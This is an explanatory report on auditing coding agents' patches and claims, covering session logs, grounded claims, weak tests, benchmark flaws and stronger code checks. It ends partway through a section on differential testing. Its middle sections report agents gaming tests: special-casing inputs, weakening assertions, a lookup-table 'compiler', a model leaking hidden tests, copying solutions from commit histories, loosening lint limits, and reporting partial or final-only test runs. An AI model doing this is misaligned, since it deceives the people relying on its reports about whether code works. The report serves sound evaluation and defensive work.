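# Checking a coding agent's code changes and its claims about the codebase across many sessions

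## The records of a coding agent's session and what can be checked in them

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to do software work. Someone describes a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent searches the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its change history), opens and edits files, and runs commands. It then delivers a set of changes, usually with a short report on what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used agents.

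Someone then has to decide whether to accept the changes. People traditionally read them line by line, but agents now write more than people can read. The usual substitutes are a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, and a *linter*, which inspects source code without running it and reports violations of fixed rules. In practice, people treat either result as a yes or no for the whole change. The records of the agent's work contain much more information, including which files the agent opened, what it ran, what output it got, and what it stated about the code along the way.

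### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in that text. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected logs of about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers and described the loop at three levels. A *session* is one continuous piece of work between a user (or an automated job) and the agent, with its full log. Within a session, the user makes one or more *requests*, such as to repair a failing test, and the agent resolves each request in *steps*.

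At each step, the software sends the model its context, which consists of the conversation so far, the contents of the files it has read and the output of the commands it has run. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "read this file", "replace these lines" or "run this command". The software executes each call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer, and the user can then make another request.

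In Claude Code, running shell commands, reading files and editing files make up more than 80% of all tool calls, and the three most common types in Codex are similar. A request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average. Sessions vary far more. The median session had 25 tool calls and the average was 101, but the longest 1% had more than 1,400. Zhu and colleagues drew these figures from research work within their own circle, so the numbers may differ at a bank or a game studio, but the very long sessions matter for anyone who plans to read logs by hand.

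An agent's statements about a repository depend mainly on what its tool calls have fetched, which in a large project is a small part of the whole. In a process called compaction, the software replaces earlier material, including fetched files, with a summary when the context nears the model's limit. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions (18.4% with Codex, 4.5% with Claude Code). After compaction, the agent works from a summary of a file it fetched earlier, even where the log still holds the file's full text.

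The session produces a *patch*, the set of code changes that the agent submits. A patch is defined relative to the *base commit*, the exact version of the repository from which the agent started. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs leading up to the patch.

### What a session log holds and what it lacks

Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default. The formats differ, but Zhu and colleagues found the same kinds of entry in both.

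| Entry | Content | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Model, permission mode, title of the session | Which sessions are comparable |
| User messages | Full text of each request | What the task required |
| Tool calls | The tool and its exact arguments | What the agent searched for, ran and changed, including edits that it later undid |
| Tool results | Full text of what came back: file contents, test output, error messages | What the agent had seen by a given moment |
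| Agent's messages | Text for the user, between steps and at the end | What the agent claimed |
| Reasoning | Encrypted text | Only that the model reasoned at this point |

Each entry has a timestamp, and each model call has a count of the tokens (word fragments) that it consumed and produced.

The most serious gap in the table is its last row, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. It contains the agent's fullest account of what it believes about the code, but commercial providers mostly hide it. Researchers who want to read it therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and their findings may not apply to the products most developers use. Even when the text is available, it isn't a transcript of the model's computation, because a model can write one reason and act on another. When the chain of thought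 is hidden, the agent's messages and final report are the only statements left to check.

A log also holds only the parts of the repository that the agent opened. Checking a claim about the rest requires the code at the base commit, so that commit's identifier should be stored with the log. Without it, a claim that was true when the agent made it can look false later because someone has since changed the file.

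Actions outside the repository are harder still to check. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an agent that decides to open a support ticket. The log records the outgoing call and the ticket service creates the ticket, but the agent's process crashes before it stores the reply. After a restart, the transcript shows an unanswered request, or nothing at all, although the ticket exists. The same can happen with a deployment or a merge. Agents also sometimes issue several tool calls at once, so an entry in the transcript need not have been caused by the one before it. Jarmak proposes a stream of typed events that identifies the step that caused each event and records separately whether an action was sent, whether it took effect and whether its result was saved. Jarmak supports this proposal with engineering arguments and demonstrations, but cites no controlled comparison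 with plain transcripts. The problem is smaller for ordinary edits, since anyone can inspect the files afterwards.

Even in a complete log of a successful run, an entry showing passing tests proves only that the command ran and printed that output. It doesn't show whether the tests exercised the behaviour the user asked for, or whether the same agent would get the same result if it ran the task again.

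Privacy measures further reduce what the records contain. Before publishing their collection, Zhu and colleagues removed the text of user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs and kept only the character counts. The public version is good for studying cost and speed, but it can't be used to check what an agent said. Such checks depend on organisations that keep their own full logs, with rules on who may read them.

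### Correct, true and grounded

A finished session raises three questions: whether the patch is correct, whether the agent's claims are true, and whether the agent had grounds for making them. Almost any combination of answers is possible, and each question requires different evidence.

A *correct patch* does what the requirement asks and breaks nothing that should keep working. A *plausible patch* passes the tests it was given, whether or not it is correct. A plausible patch can be incorrect because every check relies on an *oracle*, which determines what the right result is. An oracle can be an assertion in a test, a reference program, a written requirement or a person, and any of these can be incomplete or mistaken. A check that passes an incorrect patch produces a *false acceptance*, which puts a defect into the product. If it fails a correct patch, the result is a *false rejection*,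 and a developer or an agent goes off to repair code that worked.

A *claim* is one statement by the agent, about the code, the task or its own work, that someone can judge true or false. "This function returns null for an empty list" is a claim, but "Next I will look at the parser" is a plan, which no evidence could refute. An auditor has to split a sentence that contains several claims, because some may be true and others false. A *faulty claim* is one that the evidence contradicts. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) require that the evidence concern the same subject under the same conditions, and they don't count a claim as faulty if the sources neither confirm nor refute it. They leave out claims about the agent's own edits, but everyday audits should include these, because a reviewer often relies most on a statement such as "I ran the full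 test suite and it passed".

A claim about the codebase is true if it matches the repository. It is *grounded* if the session log shows that the agent had seen something that supports it, such as a file it read or a test it ran. An agent that names the right configuration file without having opened or listed anything, perhaps because most projects of that type use the same name, has made a true but ungrounded claim. The guess does no harm this time, but the same habit will produce a false claim in the first project with an unusual layout. A grounded claim can also be false. For example, an agent might read the first half of a function and report that it rejects negative numbers, when an exception forty lines further down lets them through.

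A claim can be more or less grounded in what the agent read, whereas most claims are either true or false. The log can show that the agent read the relevant file, but a reviewer has to judge whether the lines it read were enough to support the claim. Compaction makes this harder to judge, because the agent may have seen the decisive line early in the session and no longer have it in context when it makes the claim.

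### One claim in the flipt repository

Flipt is an open-source server for feature flags, which let a company turn parts of its software on or off without a new release. It can use Redis, a fast in-memory database, as a cache, and an administrator enters the Redis settings in a configuration file. In their study of mistaken claims and failed patches, Wang and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to make Flipt reject certain invalid Redis settings. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model.

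The agent wrote a `validate` method for the Redis settings. In its chain of thought, the agent said that flipt would run this method while loading the configuration, "because it has a validate method". But the configuration loader calls `validate` only on top-level sections, and the Redis settings are nested below that level. Nothing calls the new method, so flipt still accepts settings that it should reject.

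The patch is incorrect because it fails the written requirement, but it could still be plausible. A test that creates a Redis configuration and calls the validate method directly can pass, since the method itself may be sound. Only a test that loads a whole configuration with a bad Redis setting, as an administrator would, exposes the defect. A reviewer who reads only the patch can also miss it, because the new method looks sensible and the changed lines don't show that a call is missing.

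The claim is false, and an auditor can confirm this from the loader at the base commit, either by following the code from where it reads the file to where it calls the validate methods, or by giving it an invalid setting and watching what happens. Looking up the names would not reveal the error, which is in how the parts interact, because the loader and the Redis settings both exist and the agent has just written the method. The claim is also a *key faulty claim*, meaning that a defect in the submitted patch can be traced to it. Wang and colleagues test for this link by asking whether a correction would have given the agent a chance to produce a patch without that defect. Here it would have, because an agent that knew where the loader stops could have had the surrounding section check the Redis settings.

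To check whether the claim was grounded, the auditor searches the trajectory backward from the step where the claim appears for reads of the loader. If the agent had opened only some top-level sections, each with a validate method that the loader does call, it had evidence for a pattern but overgeneralized from it. If it had opened the loader and missed the limit, it misread good evidence. If it had opened neither, it was guessing from how such programs usually work. Wang and colleagues describe claims about existing code in general as inferences from code that the agent has "read only in part", and the agent's stated reason, that the method exists, fits that description. If the agent had instead guessed, without looking, that the loader stops at the top level, the claim would have been true but still ungrounded.

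A team can reject the patch once it knows the patch is wrong, but to see where to repair it, the team needs to know which claim is false. To prevent similar mistakes, it also needs to know why the agent believed the claim. An instruction to read the calling code before relying on it would help an agent that never opened the loader, but would do little for one that read the loader and misunderstood it.

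### Why single sessions are not enough

Nobody can work through every session like this. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026, respondents reported that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code for work on average. This figure is rough, since developers chose from broad percentage bands and the averages for agent-written, assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40% of the pull requests (proposals to merge a patch into a project) on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of over 700 software companies that put the agents' share at 10.8% as of March. Reviewers were strained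 even so, and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49% after companies adopted agents. Studying sessions together can also reveal patterns that no single log would show. In one session, a validate method that nothing calls looks like a slip. If the same thing turned up in 200 of 10,000 sessions, each time because an agent added code and assumed that the surrounding program would find it, it would be a habit, and someone could look for its cause in the model, its instructions or its tools.

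An *error class* is a kind of mistake, defined closely enough that two people would label the same cases, and a *codebook* is the written list of error classes with rules for what each includes and excludes. "Misunderstood the code" is too loose to be an error class, but "added a method that nothing calls, while claiming that existing code would call it" is much closer. A *detector* is any rule, program or model that flags sessions or patches as containing a given error. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. If a detector flags 160 of those 10,000 sessions and 120 of the flags are right, its precision is 75%. If the 10,000 sessions contain 200 real cases, its recall is 60%. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone only has to read the 160 flagged sessions. Recall is harder, because someone has to find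 the 80 missed cases among the 9,840 unflagged sessions.

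## What passing tests and clean linter reports do and do not show

When a suite of 300 tests passes, that version of the program has given the expected results on the tests' inputs, on that machine and with those library versions. Anyone who concludes from this that the patch is correct also assumes that the inputs cover the behaviour that matters, that the expected results are right, and that all 300 tests ran.

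Most of the evidence on how often these assumptions fail comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the developers' fix, and submits a patch. The benchmark runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen: tests that fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, and regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened by hand in 2024.

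### How a green test run can mislead

One SWE-bench task concerns PolyFit, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to data. The issue asked for it to handle missing values in x or y, but the developers' test only tried data with values missing from both. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent's patch that removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. The patch passed the test, but the function stops with an error when only x has a missing value, a case the issue plainly covers.

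Yu and Zhu's team had a language model write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) deliberately generated plausible but incorrect patches and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger test suites rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests were initially too strict. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks where new tests depended on quirks of the developers' own fix, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

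Teams often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests execute, but a test can execute a changed line without checking its effect. For example, a test that calls a discount function and asserts only that the result isn't null will pass even if the function returns the wrong price.

When an agent reports that the tests it wrote pass, that may mean only that the script didn't crash. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. In the five that wrote enough test files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. Printing helps an agent see what the code does, but a print statement can't fail. Writing more tests also wasn't associated with solving more tasks. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the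 tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files, none showed a statistically significant change in tasks solved.

Agent-written tests in open-source projects look better than these working files. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed 14.63% of agents' assertions as weak, only slightly more than the share for humans. But its classifier failed to recognise 11.58% of agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of humans', which makes the comparison less secure.

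Skipped tests are easier to overlook. Many test runners report success even when they skip tests, for example because the agent's sandbox has no database. A run with "312 passed, 41 skipped" counts as a success, but if the patch changes database code and the 41 are the database tests, the patch is untested. An agent can also run one test file and report the result as if it had run the whole suite. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and outcome of every test along with the logs, because an overall exit status doesn't distinguish a skipped test from a passing one.

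The program that reads the results can also be wrong. SWE-bench extracts test names and outcomes from a text log by matching patterns. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, and the parser mistook the description "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Using a repaired parser, Yu and Zhu's team found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had marked as passing. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found the opposite error in a task from the astronomy library astropy, where the benchmark had marked all eight agents studied as failures although they had passed every test. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed that fault.

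Finally, a *flaky* test gives different results on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on a network. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. Flakiness can also hide a defect. If a bug makes the suite fail in half of all runs, an agent that runs the suite up to three times, stopping when it passes, will get a pass in seven cases out of eight. The session log shows the earlier failed runs, but the agent's final report may mention only the last one.

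### Linters and type checkers

Linters and type checkers don't run the code, so they also cover lines that no test reaches. A type checker verifies that values match their declared types, so that a function written for a date never receives text. A linter looks for patterns such as a forbidden call, an unused variable or an overlong function. Both are usually fast enough for an agent to run after every edit.

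Neither tool compares the program with what the user wanted. Both accept a function that subtracts sales tax instead of adding it, because it still takes a number and returns a number. The unused `validate` method in flipt could also pass, since it can be tidy and correctly typed. A custom rule could require that every settings section's validation be called, but somebody would have to think of that mistake first.

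Evidence on how these tools perform with coding agents is thin. The most detailed account, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), comes from a developer who rebuilt an internal analytics dashboard with agents and watched what each tool caught. The most useful lint rules limited the number of arguments to a function, the length of functions and files, and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function). None of these rules was on by default in ESLint, the linter used, so a clean report under the default settings would not have shown whether the code met these limits.

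The tools helped most as early warnings. The developer added a rule that code that talks to outside services must never import from the layer above it, with an error message explaining the intended structure. The agent broke such rules a handful of times and corrected itself after reading the messages, before anyone had to review the code. But these rules can check only what shows in imports, file names and folders. They didn't prevent a design in which changing how users pick a date range touched more than 40 files. A review by a language model traced that problem to parameters repeated at every level of the code.

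A clean report can also result from relaxed rules. The developer allowed the agent to suppress a warning if it gave a reason, or to raise a limit slightly. The agent often raised the complexity limit, although it proposed good simplifications when the developer pressed it. These exceptions were a good place to start a code review. Obeying the rules also had side effects. To stay within length limits, the agent split components into ever smaller ones, which then passed long lists of values down the chain.

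This account describes one developer's experience with one application. The developer had no comparison group, didn't count the defects that got through, and worried that clean reports might create "a false sense of security". The account supports running linters while the agent works, but not treating a clean report as evidence that the code behaves correctly.

### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

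In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

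Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, counting patches that failed the tests as rejected, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

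The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as noise and assumes that the same noise affected agents' patches. Both assumptions are debatable, since some objections to the old human patches may have been sound, and maintainers may have recognised some of those patches and approved them with little scrutiny. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

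The share of false acceptances must be smaller than the share of rejections, because maintainers rejected some patches only for poor quality. They could object that a patch didn't resolve the issue, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two objections point to false acceptances. A patch with only the third problem still does what the requirement asks, so passing it was correct. The mix of objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failures of core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many cases moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

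METR also expressed the gap as a difference in *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the difference is large but considers the exact values rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

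Maintainers in the study ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favored the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage in having only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback. METR tested no model released in 2026, so the figure of one half may not hold for the agents that teams use now. The study also doesn't measure how the code holds up to changes made after the merge decision.

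### Correct patches that fail the tests

METR made only a small check for the opposite error, where tests reject a valid patch. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found this error in one issue. METR hadn't picked these patches at random. OpenAI found the problem far more often among hard tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

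In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. One task was to make the code-checking tool pylint read type hints when it draws diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote as part of their fix. An agent that solves the problem with a different function name fails with an import error before the tests check any behaviour. In a further 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the task didn't describe. For example, the developers of the mathematics library sympy fixed three issues together. The benchmark describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

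The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 sampled problems, which a model often failed. A test that rejects correct patches makes a problem look hard, so such tests are overrepresented in a sample like this. About 82 of the sampled problems were flawed. Even if none of the other 362 had a similar flaw, the rate for all 500 would be about 16%. That minimum is still above the 5–10% of tasks in the benchmark that Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated to be flawed. The sample is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because models pass those easily.

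An unfair test can reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved. The model used knowledge of a later version of the project, which no agent has when it works on a company's new feature.

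OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, to developers, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

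This figure has a wider base than the first because the filter screened every public task. But it mixes errors in both directions. The engineers named low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The count would also miss any flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set and estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range is lower, but it covers a narrower category of problem.

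These rates don't apply to a company's own test suite, but the mechanisms behind them do. Developers write most tests alongside one particular implementation, and a test that checks for the exact wording of an error message will fail a patch that improves the wording. An agent that sees the failure may then undo the improvement to make the test pass.

### When the agent works towards the signal

An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass is selecting for code that passes them, whether or not it has any tendency to cheat. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which models repaired code using tests that another program had generated, while the researchers withheld the benchmark's own tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches initially passed the generated tests, but 50 of them failed the withheld ones. After the model refined its patches against the generated tests, 251 passed, but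 64 of them failed the withheld tests. Refinement therefore added 22 apparent successes, but it also increased the number of wrong patches among them by 14. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, though the experiment covers only these two older models and one way of refining patches.

A cruder shortcut is *special-casing*, in which the code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the work. An agent with permission to edit the tests can instead weaken them by deleting an assertion, widening a tolerance or marking a test to be skipped. Researchers call such behaviour *reward hacking* because the agent raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

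*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combined those features, as a real query would, without adding requirements. All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code the gap was roughly 43–48 percentage points, whichever search method the researchers used with it. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a lookup table.

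Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails leaves the same gap as one that memorises answers. Longer programs had larger gaps, which fits either explanation, and program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. But the gap matters to a team deciding whether to trust passing tests, whatever its cause, because the program's users will combine features too.

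*EvilGenie* (2025) tested for gaming of the tests and found it in all three proprietary coding agents it examined. The agents did this even on clearly stated problems, but far more often on ambiguous ones. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, so newer models don't necessarily cheat more. Agents can also pass tests by copying existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

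METR (2026) showed how much this can distort a measurement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own suite of software tasks in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

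| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour was the same in each case. Each rule also has its own bias. Counting cheats as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while leaving them out removed the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

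A team can make it harder for the agent to game the tests by keeping some where it can't read or edit them, and by reviewing any change to a test file before the rest of the patch. The hidden tests stop helping once the agent receives their results, because it can then work towards passing those too. Neither measure shows whether an agent that passed honestly worked carelessly. Finding that out requires reading the trajectory.

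### What a single bit discards

A single pass or fail result covers every requirement at once. A patch that breaks one of ten required behaviours fails just as an empty patch does, and a passing result doesn't identify the requirements that no test covered. Rating patches on a scale can add much of the missing detail. In METR's review of human patches, maintainers approved only 68% of them, but judged the whole group to be on average about 90% of the way to something they would merge. Most of the rejected patches needed a small correction, which a reviewer couldn't have known from the verdicts alone.

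A pass/fail result doesn't show why a test failed. The cause can be a defect in the patch, an unreasonable test, a missing database or a misread log, and each has to be fixed in a different place. An agent told only that the tests failed will probably edit the code, because that is its job. Wu and colleagues propose keeping a short record with every result: who wrote the tests and whether the agent saw them, which behaviours they cover, where the expected results came from, what the run skipped or repeated, and how people settled disputed cases. They haven't yet tested whether such records save reviewers any work.

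A verdict also doesn't show how reliable it is. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-generated patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118. A majority vote on the other 71 would have produced a yes or no for each patch and hidden the disagreement.

How far to trust a test result also depends on how good the agent is. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran agent-generated tests against many candidate patches for 619 tasks. The tests that caught the most wrong patches, 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If a team applied tests with these rates to 100 patches, 50 of them correct, about 31 would pass, and 81% of those would be correct. If a better agent produced 80 correct patches out of 100, about 95% of the passing patches would be correct, but about 58 patches would fail, and 69% of those would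 also be correct. The exact rates are uncertain because the benchmark's labels come from its official tests and share their faults. Still, most patches that failed these tests would be wrong if they came from the weaker agent but correct if they came from the stronger one.

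## Stronger checks that run the code

NodeBB is open-source forum software in which users label their topics with tags. One SWE-bench Pro task was to reserve certain tags, such as `locked`, for privileged users. In their study of faulty claims, Wang and colleagues describe an attempt at this task by an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent's chain of thought includes the question of whether capital letters should matter and the answer "Probably exact". Its patch therefore checks for an exact match between the user's input and the reserved tags. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case and trims surrounding spaces before storing it, so an ordinary user who types `LOCKED` passes the check and creates the reserved tag `locked`. The patch failed the benchmark's tests for other reasons, and none of those tests covers this bypass.

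Several kinds of check run the code more thoroughly than a selected set of tests does. They rely on different oracles, and the table lists them roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Check | Oracle | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All existing tests | Assertions that developers wrote earlier | A test of behaviour that the task was meant to change |
| New tests from the requirement | The test writer's reading of the requirement | A test for a detail that the requirement leaves open |
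| Differential testing | Another version of the program | A difference that the requirement allows |
| Property-based testing and fuzzing | A general rule, or just "no crash" | An input that the program never has to handle |
| Mutation testing | The current code, since this checks the tests and not the patch | A planted change that has no effect on behaviour |
| Formal proof | A formal specification | Correct code for which the tool finds no proof |

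### Running every existing test

Agents often run only the test files closest to their change. A fuller check runs the whole suite on the base commit and again with the patch, and compares the results test by test. Any test that passed before and fails now needs an explanation. Rerunning the failing tests helps exclude flaky ones.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the test files on 877 plausible patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark itself runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed a test of the matching decoding function in another file.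 The researchers ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, because those don't affect what the program does.

The three agents are old, so the 7.8% may not hold for current ones. The check is still worth running because it takes only machine time. It can't catch the NodeBB bypass, though, because the restriction on tags is new and no existing test covers it.

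### Tests written from the requirement

Checking new behaviour requires new tests based on the requirement, and models increasingly write them. At least one test should fail on the base commit, which shows that it detects the missing behaviour, and all of them should pass with the patch applied.

*SWEPatchTest*, published in October 2026, measures how well models do this. Its 619 tasks cover ten programming languages and come with 82,579 candidate patches, of which 27,749 pass the official tests and 54,830 fail them. An agent writes a test suite for each task, and the benchmark runs that suite on the buggy code, the developers' fix and every candidate patch. A suite reproduces the issue if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fix. The benchmark also calculates the share of wrong patches the suite rejects and the share of correct patches it accepts. The strictest score counts only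 the tasks where the suite reproduces the issue and judges every patch correctly. Crashes and timeouts earn no credit.

| Model | Reproduces the issue | Rejects wrong patches | Accepts correct patches | Makes no error on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
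| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

Kimi K3's suites reproduced only a third of the issues but still rejected 80% of the wrong patches. A high rejection rate is easy to get, since a suite that fails every patch would score 100%. In the last column, one wrong verdict or one mislabelled patch loses the task, and a task has 133 candidate patches on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the two Claude models in that column isn't statistically significant. For a team that wants to filter patches, the acceptance rates matter more. Even Claude Opus 5's tests would have rejected a third of the correct patches. Rates on everyday work may be better, because the benchmark left out issues that models reproduced consistently.

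One task comes from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when an administrator listed several default network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's suite didn't, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error for an empty list, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't mention the order or the empty list, so someone who knows the project would have to decide whether either matters.

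Tests can also be wrong in the same way as the patch. If the model that wrote the NodeBB patch also wrote its tests, it would probably check that an ordinary user can't submit `locked`, and that test would pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which code and tests based on the same misreading fail on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. Two agents that run on the same model may also share tendencies from their training.

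In experiments, models wrote worse tests after seeing faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports a fault-detection rate of 14% for tests generated after faulty code, significantly lower than for tests generated independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that were given buggy code wrote more tests whose expected results matched the bug (3.84% of the total) than tests that exposed it (2.98%). *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes a planted fault that inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so that the default call raised an error. The generated test expected that error, so it would fail once someone fixed the code. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an exception, compared with 3–9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A reviewer with little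 time could therefore start with the generated tests that expect exceptions.

Hiding the code from the test writer solves only part of the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the suites accepted a correct human implementation in only 30–56% of cases. They rejected 13–84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model. The 13% is for Claude Fable 5 on projects where it had itself produced a wrong implementation, which is consistent with the model misreading the specification the same way in its code and its tests. But there were only seven such projects, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 29%.

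A specification can also omit facts that are in the code. For NodeBB, the test writer should see the request and the base commit, which contains the code that cleans the tags, but not the patch.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where they behave differently, so nobody has to write down the expected results. In a benchmark, the second version can be the developers' own fix.

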